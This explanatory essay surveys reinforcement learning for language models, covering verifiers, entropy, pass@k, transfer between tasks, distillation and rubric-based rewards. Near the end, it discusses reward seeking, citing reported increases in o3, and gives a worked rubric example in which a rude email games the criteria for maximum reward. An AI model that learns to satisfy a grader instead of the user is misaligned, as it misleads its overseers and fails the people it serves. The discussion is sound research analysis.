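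By late 2026, models trained with this recipe prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often complete software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. RL therefore works on more than toy problems, and it can work on tasks done in words and symbols.

### The objection that these tasks are checkable

But a sceptic can say that a program can check a proof or test software, and that nothing comparable exists for a letter to a bereaved friend. Will Brown, who leads applied research at the AI company Prime Intellect, similarly argued in a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026) that in many real tasks the developer only gradually learns what the agent should have done, and that a better algorithm doesn't help with that.

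R1's training shows how much having a verifier matters. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero against verifiers for 10,400 steps. It used the same algorithm to train R1 to be helpful in general, but it included reward models in only the last 400 steps because R1 might have learned to exploit them with longer training.

In defense of this view, the DeepSeek researchers argue that RL can eventually master any task that a verifier can judge, however hard the task is for people, and that the range of such tasks keeps growing. Mathematicians, for example, can write proofs in a formal language that a computer checks. But the researchers concede that they have no reliable reward for writing, and that extending pure RL to tasks like it is an open problem.

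Yao thinks the same recipe will work on any task developers can evaluate, so the main job now is to decide what to evaluate. He says it can handle creative writing as well as mathematics and software, but gives no results for creative writing. InstructGPT is better evidence, because training with PPO against a learned score clearly improved its open-ended answers. It didn't show that such training can continue for as long, or achieve as much, as training against a verifier.

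The case that RL needs no new algorithm for language is therefore strong, but open-ended tasks may still be harder than games. Yao counts the reward as part of the environment, so someone who accepts everything he says about algorithms and priors can still believe that the main obstacle is the lack of a score.

Yao himself thinks that the usual environments leave out important features of real work. He believes this explains why AI had beaten world champions and passed difficult exams without much visible effect on the economy, which he called the "utility problem". A programmer gets better at working on a company's code with each job, but an agent in a test starts every job as if it were the first. The agent also usually receives a task, works alone and gets a score, whereas a customer service agent has to deal with the customer throughout. A test of the email to Sam would normally end with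 the first draft, although a real user might then ask for changes.

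## Whether the number of actions still matters after pretraining

At every step a language model can choose any token in its vocabulary, but after pretraining a few tokens hold nearly all the probability. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) argues that this makes the size of the vocabulary a minor concern. The paper points out that the frequent earlier reports of simple RL methods failing with this many actions came from experiments that started with random or weakly trained networks.

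In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on example conversations, probability was most spread out at the first token of a reply. After that, about 60% of it went to the single most likely token and more than 90% to the 16 most likely, out of a vocabulary of 32,000.

### How many replies are left

*Entropy*, a standard measure of uncertainty, turns such figures into an effective number of options. If the possible tokens have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy in units called nats is

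$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i.$$

When $n$ tokens are equally likely, $H$ equals $\ln n$, so $e^H$ is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same entropy. Given the Llama figures, the entropy is at most about 2.75 nats, even if the model divides the rest of the probability as evenly as possible, which is equivalent to choosing among about 16 equally likely tokens instead of 32,000.

The entropies of successive tokens add up. Suppose that a model averages 0.5 nats per token and writes a reply of 20 tokens, slightly shorter than the brief email to Sam. The effective number of replies is

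$$e^{20\times 0.5}=e^{10}\approx 22{,}000,$$

while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^{20}\approx 10^{94}$ strings of that length. Even at 2.75 nats per token, the effective number would be only about 10<sup>24</sup>.

A training run of 5.3 million attempts, like R1-Zero's, could cover 22,000 replies many times over. But the effective number of replies still grows exponentially with length. At 0.5 nats per token, a 300-token reply has about 10<sup>65</sup> effective versions, and no training run could try more than a tiny fraction of them. The prior helps mainly by making sensible replies more likely. Nearly all of the 10<sup>94</sup> strings are gibberish, but most of the 22,000 are probably emails that someone could send.

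### Training with the simplest algorithm

PPO's value model and clipping exist largely to stop noisy updates from ruining the policy. Ahmadian and colleagues expected a pretrained model to need much less of this protection. They used REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method from 1992, treating the whole reply as one action and using a running average of past rewards as the baseline. They also tried *REINFORCE leave-one-out* (RLOO), in which the model writes several replies to each prompt. The baseline for each reply is the average reward of the others. If four replies earn 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0, the first has a baseline of 0.4 and an advantage of 0.8.

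Both test tasks were open-ended. The models, Pythia and Llama versions with about 7 billion parameters, had to summarise Reddit posts or answer requests as a helpful assistant. GPT-4 compared their outputs with reference answers and preferred the models' outputs this often:

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Assistant (Pythia) | Assistant (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
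| RLOO, four replies per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

Removing the clip from PPO did not hurt performance and may have helped slightly. The clip had taken effect less than 5% of the time on average. On Schulman and colleagues' simulated robots, by contrast, removing it had made the average score negative. PPO also did better the less it relied on its value model, and the DeepSeek researchers later had to tune that reliance.

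The table probably exaggerates PPO's weakness. On Llama, its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, and GPT-4 may have preferred fuller answers. More importantly, REINFORCE worked even though it chose each summary as a single action from an astronomical number of possibilities. GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the reference ones 71% of the time, which we wouldn't expect if the number of actions were the main obstacle.

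### Most tokens are hardly choices

An average doesn't show how much the model's uncertainty varies from word to word. The model has several likely ways to continue an email after "Hi Sam," but is almost certain to write "Thursday" after "Could you send new ones by".

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether RL needs the near-certain tokens. The researchers trained models on mathematics problems but updated them only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. An 8-billion-parameter model learned about as well as it did with training on all tokens, and a 32-billion-parameter model learned better. Training only on the other 80% worked much worse.

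A reply of 300 tokens may therefore contain only about 60 decisions that matter for RL. This also makes credit assignment easier, because fewer tokens could have caused the result.

### What many attempts reveal

The concentration of probability also has a drawback. RL learns from what the model writes, so it may miss a good answer that the model almost never writes. Researchers investigate this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. For a single problem, we can calculate pass@k in the same way as the chance of a success in a training batch.

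RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose that it makes a model much better at one problem and slightly worse at another:

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Pass@1 | 16% | 45% |
| Pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

A user who asks once is better off with the trained model. But with enough attempts, the original model can solve both problems, while the trained one can solve only A.

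Yue and colleagues found something similar in 2025. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that base models (pretrained but without RL) matched or overtook their RL-trained versions when $k$, the number of attempts per problem, was large. Yue's team concluded that RL mostly *sharpens* the model, making it more likely to use reasoning it already preferred.

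Several later experiments support this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model had failed before RL and solved after it. Given 64 attempts at each, the original model solved all 29. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compared models before and after RL on physics problems, with eight attempts at each. The base models solved 85% of the problems that the RL-trained models solved. In 5,400 comparisons, only the RL-trained model succeeded 392 times, and only the base model succeeded 457 times.

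*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning can leave a model able to carry out solutions that it has largely stopped starting. It followed a GRPO run on arithmetic problems that have several valid solutions. Between steps 25 and 450, pass@1 rose from 12.1% to 42.9%, while pass@256 fell from 75.0% to 62.1%. Valid solutions found by a separate program became less likely, and most of the drop came at the start of the solution. Per token, log-probability fell about eleven times as much before the first arithmetic operator as after it.

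However, large values of $k$ can overstate the base model's ability, because a lucky answer counts as much as a sound solution. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass@256 of about 23%.

There is also evidence that RL can take a model beyond what its base model could do. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reported that prolonged RL led to reasoning strategies that the base model didn't produce even with extensive sampling. Sun, Cao and colleagues likewise concluded that a model can discover something new through RL if the training is set up well. Shen and colleagues reported sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes similar breakthroughs, in which a model fails a hard problem for many training steps and then abruptly becomes able to solve it.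 Practice on other problems may slowly raise the chance of success until one attempt earns a reward.

For a stricter test, *MATH-Beyond* (2025) collected problems that common open models of up to 8 billion parameters fail even with many attempts. If RL teaches one of these models to solve them, it has done more than make occasional successes more frequent. Based on earlier results, the paper concluded that the usual RL methods mostly sharpen abilities models already have.

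### Learning chess with 81 tokens

This dispute is hard to settle with ordinary language models, because nobody can list every sensible next step in a proof. In chess, the legal moves are easy to list and a strong program can evaluate each one, so Shen and colleagues trained language models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to read and write only chess.

Their vocabulary contained 81 tokens. A move took four of them: one for the piece, one for the square it left, one for the square it reached, and one for special cases such as check or castling. The training had the same stages as a chatbot's:

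1. In pretraining, the models learned to predict the next token in games between people on the website Lichess.
2. They then learned from examples to write out several possible continuations before choosing one. This imitated the way a reasoning model thinks before it answers, but in chess moves instead of words.
3. Finally, they practised chess puzzles with GRPO. They received a reward of 1 if every move in their solution was correct and 0 otherwise.

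The researchers tried 36 combinations of pretraining and RL and tested the models on 1,480 puzzles at five levels of difficulty.

Pretraining largely determined how well a model did after RL. The better a model had become at predicting human moves, the higher its pass@1 after a given amount of RL. The rank correlation between prediction error and later success was −0.93 with little RL and −0.99 with a lot, where −1 would be a perfect match. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL. Shen and colleagues summarised both effects in one formula:

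$$R=f(L)+g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{ref}}}.$$

Here $R$ is pass@1 after RL, $L$ is the prediction error after pretraining, $N$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens. $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the computation used for RL, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount. Each tenfold increase in RL computation adds the same amount, $g$, to pass@1, and $g$ depends more on $T$ than on $N$. The formula stops being accurate once a model has nearly mastered the puzzles.

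For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute to devote to RL rose from 5% with a small compute budget to 32% with a large one. RL was a poor use of compute until the model had learned enough from human games, which fits Yao's claim that priors are important.

RL raised pass@1 in every run. Pass@16 rose sharply at first and then more slowly in the 20-million-parameter model, but in the larger models it stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell. Spending the same computation on more pretraining could raise pass@16 more than RL did.

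To find out why, the researchers compared the probability of every legal move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened a correct move that was already among the model's three most probable moves. On harder ones, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. For users, this was a real discovery, because the model had almost never played the move before. But on the same hard puzzles, RL also more often strengthened a wrong move that was already probable, while the correct move stayed out of the top three. The gains and losses partly cancelled out, so pass@16 hardly changed.

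The models' written reasoning also improved unevenly. After RL, they considered more and better candidate moves but did not look further ahead, and they still struggled with continuations longer than five moves.

The chess study is strong evidence against vocabulary size as the main obstacle. Its models had only 81 tokens to choose from, several hundred times fewer than a chatbot, yet they had the same difficulties. They rarely solved the hardest puzzles, and RL made them more reliable without greatly widening the range of puzzles they could solve. A chess model differs greatly from a chatbot, but Shen and colleagues found the same link between pretraining and RL in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text.

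### Problems that stay at zero

An average score can hide this pattern. *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs* (Noukhovitch, 2026) examined an RL run on Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in which the model's score on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 rose steadily. Noukhovitch labelled a problem hard if the model had failed all 32 attempts at it before RL, and divided the rest into medium and easy. Average accuracy started at 0% on the hard problems, 3.8% on the medium ones and 22.7% on the easy ones.

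Performance on the easy problems improved drastically, but most of the hard ones were still unsolved in 32 attempts at the end. Noukhovitch calls this the Matthew effect, after a verse in Matthew's Gospel about giving more to those who already have. The unsolved problems may still be solvable, since a model with a 2% chance on each attempt would fail all 32 about half the time. But when success is this rare, a batch of ordinary size will usually contain no successful attempts to reinforce.

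*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) found the same difficulty in training data. A 1.7-billion-parameter model failed all 64 attempts at 147 of 2,000 competition problems, and it learned nothing from most of those 147 throughout training. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), concentrating on hard problems raised pass@k, but with long training the model gradually lost its ability to solve easy ones.

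Noukhovitch proposes a remedy called Never Give Up, a training method intended for mathematics and code. Other researchers help the model so that at least some attempts succeed. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* uses guidance from a teacher. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses hints, and found that abstract, high-level ones worked best. Revealing the answer made results worse, and hints helped most after ordinary GRPO had stopped making progress.

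*The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) suggests that many of these failures occur because the model keeps repeating one approach. The researchers took problems on which a whole batch of attempts had failed and directed the model to a different strategy, chosen with hindsight. It then solved substantially more of them than it did without that direction. Cutting the vocabulary would not help with such problems, because the model is exploring too few of its options.

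### Several unlikely choices in one answer

Having many possible actions does make RL harder when a language model is trained from scratch. Shen and colleagues cite enormous action spaces, along with extremely rare rewards, to explain why teaching a language model to reason by RL alone isn't yet practical.

A narrower version of the view still holds after pretraining. The difficulty depends on how many unlikely choices a good answer requires, and hardly at all on how many tokens the model could have written instead. If a good answer needs one choice that the model makes 1% of the time, it will turn up about once in 100 attempts, but if it needs three such choices, it will turn up about once in a million, too rarely for RL to learn from it.

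By this measure, much open-ended writing is easy. A good chatbot asked to make the email to Sam friendlier will write something acceptable on almost every attempt, so RL has plenty of usable replies to compare from the start. A truly original poem may need a long series of choices that the model would rarely make. The lack of a score also matters more for such a poem, because reward models are least reliable on unusual writing.

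## Whether skill learned on checkable tasks carries over to open-ended ones

Developers can score a mathematical answer far more reliably than a poem, so they would benefit if training on checkable tasks also made a model better at open-ended ones. In the best controlled comparison so far, training on checkable tasks improved performance on open-ended tasks much less than training on open-ended requests did. In the same comparison, training a small model on conversation improved its mathematics about as much as training it on mathematics did.

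### One network for many tasks

DeepMind's first Atari agents each learned one game, while a chatbot may have to use the same parameters to answer questions about a tenancy dispute, a soup recipe and a death in the family. Sharing parameters helps when tasks require a common skill, such as following an instruction or keeping track of a long text, but an update that improves one kind of answer can make another kind worse.

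We can write this down using the policy gradient. Let $J_A$ and $J_B$ be the expected rewards on two tasks. If an update for task A moves the shared parameters a small step of size $\eta$ along the gradient $\nabla J_A$, the reward on task B changes by approximately

$$\Delta J_B\approx\eta\,\nabla J_A\cdot\nabla J_B.$$

When the product of the two gradients is positive, practice at A helps with B. When it is negative, the tasks interfere.

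Suppose a network has only two parameters, and the gradients are $(3,1)$ for mathematics and $(-1,2)$ for chat. Their product is −1, so training on either task alone slightly harms the other. Training on both adds the gradients to give $(2,3)$, which improves both. But if the chat rewards are ten times as large, the sum is $(-7,21)$, and its product with the mathematics gradient is

$$3\times(-7)+1\times 21=0.$$

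Performance on mathematics then stops improving, although neither task has changed. Whether one network can learn two tasks together therefore depends partly on how strongly each task's reward changes the network's weights.

### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

RLVR usually trains a model on mathematics with a verifier, and RLHF usually trains it on chat with a reward model. Any difference in results could therefore come from the prompts or the reward. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varies the two separately.

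The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, using PPO on 5,000 prompts, with the same main settings each time. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from many subjects (mostly scientific) with known answers, or chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The reward came from either a verifier or a reward model, which scored the whole response without seeing the correct answer.

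The researchers then tested the models on mathematics, science, code and conversation. MATH500 contains 500 competition math problems, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model judges whether the tested model's answers to 805 requests are better than GPT-4 Turbo's. The score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins, adjusted for answer length.

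| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects | verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Many subjects | reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on chat did almost as well on MATH500 as training on mathematics, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. The difference was 0.6 points, or three problems out of 500. On the much harder AIME competition, training on mathematics did slightly better (14.3% against 11.7%).

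AlpacaEval 2 scores depended on both the training prompts and the reward. Switching from a verifier to the reward model raised scores by only 4.4 points when the model trained on mathematics prompts, but by 12.7 points when it trained on questions from many subjects. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward matters more when good responses can differ in more than the final answer, which is rare for competition mathematics problems.

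Training on a wider range of checkable questions didn't close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model that started from the same base, was trained with a verifier on 230,000 questions from many subjects. It scored 77.0 on MATH500 but only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2, about the same as the model that Yin and colleagues trained on 5,000 mathematics problems.

### Why chat training improved mathematics

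Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned to recognise correct reasoning from people's preferences. It is also likely that RL mostly brought out ability the model already had from pretraining. Training on just 1,000 chat prompts raised the MATH500 score from 71.6 to 76.4, and another 4,000 added less than three points. The AlpacaEval 2 score kept improving, from 34.8 with 1,000 prompts to 61.2 with 5,000, though the larger sets also received more training steps.

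The runs were also short, with about 61,000 attempts each. The mathematics run raised average AIME accuracy from 7.7% to 14.3%. R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million attempts, and its score on AIME 2024 rose by more than 60 points. The short runs therefore don't show that training on chat could replace long training against a verifier.

Some of the apparent transfer from mathematics to conversation probably reflects basic improvements, such as learning to end an answer. Mathematics training raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 4.3 to 29.9 without using any chat prompts, but the original model often failed to stop. On Arena-Hard, another test of open-ended answers, it hit the 4,096-token limit on a quarter of the prompts, compared with only 3% after mathematics training.

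The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already answer requests. Mathematics training with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval 2 score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while chat training with the reward model raised it to 35.1. Once a model can hold a conversation, mathematics training seems to improve its open-ended answers little.

### How far the result can be trusted

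The largest model in the experiment had 8 billion parameters and showed the same pattern as the 4-billion-parameter model. After chat training, it scored 81.0 on MATH500 and 63.6 on AlpacaEval 2. After mathematics training, it scored 82.4 and 35.6. But frontier models are far larger and are trained with RL for much longer. Yin and colleagues also tested only single replies without extended reasoning, so their results are weak evidence about long conversations or tasks with many steps.

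A language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, judged the open-ended answers. When the researchers replaced it with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chat-trained model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2 to 21.9 and the mathematics-trained model's from 29.9 to 8.9. The chat-trained model still scored higher, but its lead shrank from 31 points to 13.

Chat training also made answers longer, which may have raised the judges' scores. Length doesn't explain the whole gap, because the chat-trained model still led by 77.0 to 62.8 on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting. More seriously, no people judged the answers. The reward model and the judges may both give high scores to answers that people wouldn't, in which case some of the improvement could be over-optimisation of the kind Gao and colleagues measured.

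Chat training may not help with everything. RL on human preferences made InstructGPT worse at translation and at answering questions about a passage, and Yin and colleagues did not test either skill.

### When one kind of training undoes another

Yin and colleagues also trained models on both kinds of task. Training on mathematics first and chat second gave a score of 83.2 on MATH500, the highest of any 4-billion-parameter run, but only 48.8 on AlpacaEval 2. When chat came first, the mathematics stage lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2 to 52.2. When they followed chat with questions from many subjects instead, the score was almost unchanged at 60.4.

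These losses may be less serious than they look. On Arena-Hard, every two-stage model scored between 78.7 and 81.6, about the same as the 79.4 for the model trained on chat alone. If mathematics training had badly damaged open-ended answers, we would expect lower scores on both tests.

Training on a mixture of the two kinds of prompt also worked. With half mathematics and half chat, and the reward model scoring both, the model reached 78.6 on MATH500 and 54.0 on AlpacaEval 2. Using a verifier for the mathematics half raised the MATH500 score to 81.0 but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score to 46.5. Training on chat alone had reached 61.2 on AlpacaEval 2, but the mixture contained only 2,500 chat prompts. A model trained on 3,000 chat prompts alone scored 46.4, so the verifier may not have lowered the chat score much.

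Imitation caused much more interference than RL did. When the researchers trained the base model to imitate 5,000 chat conversations, its MATH500 score fell from 71.6 to 46.2. The conversations came from a different collection, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result fits Dwarkesh's suggestion that RL overwrites less of what a model already knows.

### From simple games to mathematics

Games can be scored automatically, without a reward model or a set of problems with known answers. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a minimal form of poker) and a simple negotiation game. The same model played both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move, and received a reward of −1, 0 or 1 at the end of each game. The training included no mathematics problems.

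The researchers then tested the models on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science:

| Model | Training before the games | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | pretraining | 34.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | pretraining | 39.5% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | pretraining | 25.8% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | pretraining and instructions | 23.9% | 25.9% |
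| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | pretraining and reasoning | 60.4% | 61.8% |

Models that had only been pretrained gained 8 to 10.5 points, while those that had already learned to follow instructions or reason gained 2 points or less. As with chat training, much of the improvement probably came from bringing out abilities the models already had. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4%, so most of the gain didn't require several games.

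But performance collapsed when models practiced against an opponent that moved at random, and practice against a fixed opponent gave smaller gains than self-play. Liu and colleagues think playing taught the models useful reasoning habits, and they used GPT-4.1 to look for these habits in the models' writing. Late in training, the models worked through cases one at a time in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, perhaps because fewer mathematics problems call for it.

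All eight benchmarks have answers that can be checked, so the study shows transfer only from one kind of checkable task to another. It did not test whether poker made the models better at writing letters or giving advice.

The study tested how well skills carried over between games. A model whose training was split among three games won 59.5% of its matches against Gemini 2.0 Flash across six games, three of them new to it. The best model trained on a single game won 52.9%. In the negotiation game, however, the model trained only on that game won 39.1% and the three-game model won 33.2%. An ordinary instruction-tuned model, with only the general training that developers give a chatbot, did better than either, winning 46.2%.

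### Training specialists and combining them

Developers who want one model to be good at everything have to decide how much of each domain to include and how to weight the rewards. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) reports that this balance was hard to get right for KMed-31B, a 31-billion-parameter language model. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) points out that when a model is trained on one domain after another, the final model may depend on the order. Yin and colleagues' two-stage runs are an example.

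Many developers now avoid both problems by training separate specialist models with RL and then using them to teach a single student model. Lambert traces this method, called *multi-teacher on-policy distillation* (MOPD), to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. He says that DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models also use it.

In MOPD, as in on-policy self-distillation, the student writes an answer and learns from the teacher's probability for each token. But MOPD uses the specialists as teachers, and each prompt goes to the specialist for its domain, such as mathematics, code or following instructions.

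In *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the main part of the advantage for each token is

$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{domain}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{domain}}$ is the specialist and $\pi_\theta$ the student. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the specialist gives it 0.4, the advantage is $\ln 2\approx+0.69$. If the specialist gives it 0.05, the advantage is about −1.39. The developers add a weighted reward for the whole answer.

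If the student only copied answers that the specialists had written, it would never practise recovering from its own mistakes. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) argues that this practice matters most for a model that has to work across every domain. Solar Open 2's twelve specialists have 250 billion parameters each. Only one fits on the accelerator chips at a time, so the system swaps in the right specialist for each prompt.

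In mathematics and coding tests, MiMo-V2-Flash's student matched or beat the strongest specialist in most domains. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) reports a less successful case with Qwen3.5 models of three sizes. A student taught by several specialists did no better than one taught by the best specialist alone, and it gained little of the mathematics specialist's advantage. The researchers fixed most of this by rescaling the feedback from each domain according to how widely it varied. The improvement came mainly from reducing the feedback on following instructions, much as shrinking the oversized chat reward would help mathematics in the two-parameter example.

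Merging the specialists' parameters directly is simpler than distillation and may work nearly as well. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites an experiment in which merging recovered most of the gains from distillation. If the specialists had changed the same parameters in opposite directions, merging would have cancelled much of what they had learned.

One network can hold most of the skills of several specialist models, and at least part of the conflict between domains comes from how developers combine the training. Training specialists separately is also convenient, so their popularity is weaker evidence of conflict than it might seem. Distillation also doesn't solve the problem of scoring open-ended work. Developers would need a way to reward good condolence letters to train a specialist in writing them, before they could distill that skill into another model.

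### Combining skills that a model learned separately

Training can't cover every request a chatbot will receive. Someone may want a tenancy agreement explained to a grieving relative in simple Spanish, which combines skills the model probably learned from different examples. Handling such a request takes *compositional generalisation*, the ability to solve new problems by combining familiar parts.

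A model that can't freely combine the skills it has learned would need much more training to handle a wide range of tasks. Twenty skills can be combined in 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the model would need practice on many of these combinations rather than just on the twenty skills.

Zhang and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*, argue that even the strongest language models are still poor at applying skills learned on checkable tasks to open-ended ones. They think this weakness is largely why developers keep adding environments and longer tasks to RL, and they expect each new domain to need its own training data until models transfer skills better.

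One proposal is to improve the *harness*, the program that surrounds the model and controls what it sees at each step. In a *recursive language model*, the harness lets the model split a long task into smaller calls to itself and combine the results. Two tasks on different subjects may then involve the same kinds of small steps. If each step resembles something the model has practised, a strategy it learned on one task can work on the other.

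Hurley (2026), in *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy*, reports that Ben Burtenshaw reproduced this transfer with a 4-billion-parameter model. Hurley tested whether training also made the model more likely to apply a familiar strategy where it didn't belong. The trained model did this no more often than the original, although accuracy varied with the random seed.

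Breaking up the work suits some tasks better than others. A model can search a hundred contracts one at a time and then combine the results. A letter of condolence is harder to divide because its tone depends on the whole letter.

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found that ordinary neural networks learn to combine skills when they have more data and parameters, as long as the training examples cover the possible tasks well enough. That condition is hard to check for a chatbot because its users can ask about anything.

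It is also unclear how much RL contributes. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) trained models of 4 to 32 billion parameters to write programs from simple building blocks. The models learned to combine the blocks from worked examples before RL. A handful of examples that had no shortcut was enough, while ten times as many that allowed shortcuts didn't help. RL preserved the ability but didn't let the models combine more steps.

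*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) argues that worked examples and RL succeed together because they teach reusable skills and ways of connecting them. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found that a small model that had first learned simple rules for rewriting symbols could solve new problems after RL that rewarded only its final answers. All these tasks have checkable answers, so the results leave open whether RL helps a model combine tact with legal accuracy.

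### Strategies that work everywhere

Varied training may also spread habits that developers don't want. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a model's traits more or less common during RL. For a fixed amount of computation, the framework predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward.

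This is plausible because training in many environments gives RL fewer chances to reinforce a trick that works in only one of them. Suppose developers have 10,000 attempts to run. If they run them all in one environment, RL can reinforce such a trick up to 10,000 times. If they spread the attempts evenly over 100 environments, RL can reinforce the trick at most 100 times, but it can still reinforce a strategy that works in all of them up to 10,000 times.

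Many of these strategies, such as reading the request carefully and checking the answer, are desirable, and developers hope they will carry over from mathematics to writing. But working out what the grader rewards is also useful in every environment that has a grader. The evidence on whether RL makes models seek reward is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an increase in reward seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find one in Olmo 3.

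In mathematics with a good verifier, learning to solve the problem and learning to satisfy the grader are hard to tell apart, because satisfying the grader usually means solving the problem. The two strategies can lead to different emails to Sam, because a model that has learned to satisfy the grader would write whatever the reward model scores highly, even if Sam then misses the deadline.

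## Whether judges and rubrics can replace a score

Without a verifier, developers can break the question of whether an answer is good into smaller questions that a language model or a simple program can answer. Training on these checks raises scores on open-ended benchmarks, but a policy may learn to satisfy the checks instead of the user.

### A rubric worked by hand

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives each prompt its own list of $k$ criteria, each with a weight $w_j$. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether a reply meets each criterion and records $c_j$ as 1 or 0. In the simplest version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the reply meets:

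$$r=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}.$$

RLVR is the special case with one criterion, namely that the answer matches the known one.

Suppose a developer writes this rubric for the request to make the email to Sam friendlier:

| Criterion | Weight | Brief email | Warm email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for new figures by Thursday, without softening the deadline | 4 | yes | no ("ideally") |
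| Tells Sam that some figures are wrong | 3 | yes | yes |
| Includes a friendly remark that isn't about the figures | 2 | no | yes |
| Has no more than 30 words | 1 | yes | no |
| **Reward** | | **0.8** | **0.5** |

The brief email wins only because of the weights. If the friendly remark counted for 6 instead of 2, the warm email would win by 0.64 to 0.57. The rubric makes the trade-off between clarity and warmth explicit, but someone still has to choose the weights.

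A third reply might read, "Hi Sam, lovely weather today! Your figures are wrong, as usual. Send new ones by Thursday." It meets all four criteria and gets the maximum reward of 1, although it is ruder than the email the user wanted to soften. If these three replies formed a GRPO batch, their advantages would be about +0.16 for the brief email, −1.30 for the warm one and +1.14 for the rude one. Training would reinforce the rude email most and discourage the warm one.

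The developer can add a line against insults, but a rubric covers only the faults its writer thought of, and RL will search for the others. Karpathy described the same cycle of exploits and fixes with reward models. A rubric is at least easier to repair, because the developer can see which line is missing.

### Keywords from a good answer

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, avoid calling a judge during training. They start from a reference, a good answer to the same prompt, and build a score from it in four steps:

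1. A language model lists the key points that an answer must cover and picks out the keywords that express each one in the reference. The keywords make up about 15% of its text.
2. For each key point, a program compares the keywords in the reference with those in the new reply. It finds the longest sequence that occurs in the same order in both, and divides its length by that of the longer list. The average over the key points is the content score.
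3. The language model also writes short Python functions that check measurable features of style, such as length and formatting, and gives each a weight.
4. The reward is the average of the content and style scores.

For the email, suppose the brief version is the reference. The keywords might be "figures" and "off" for the problem, and "send", "new ones" and "Thursday" for the request. The helpful version, which offers Sam a meeting, writes "don't match mine" instead of "off". It therefore matches one of two keywords for the problem and all three for the request, which gives a content score of

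$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{3}{3}\right)=0.75.$$

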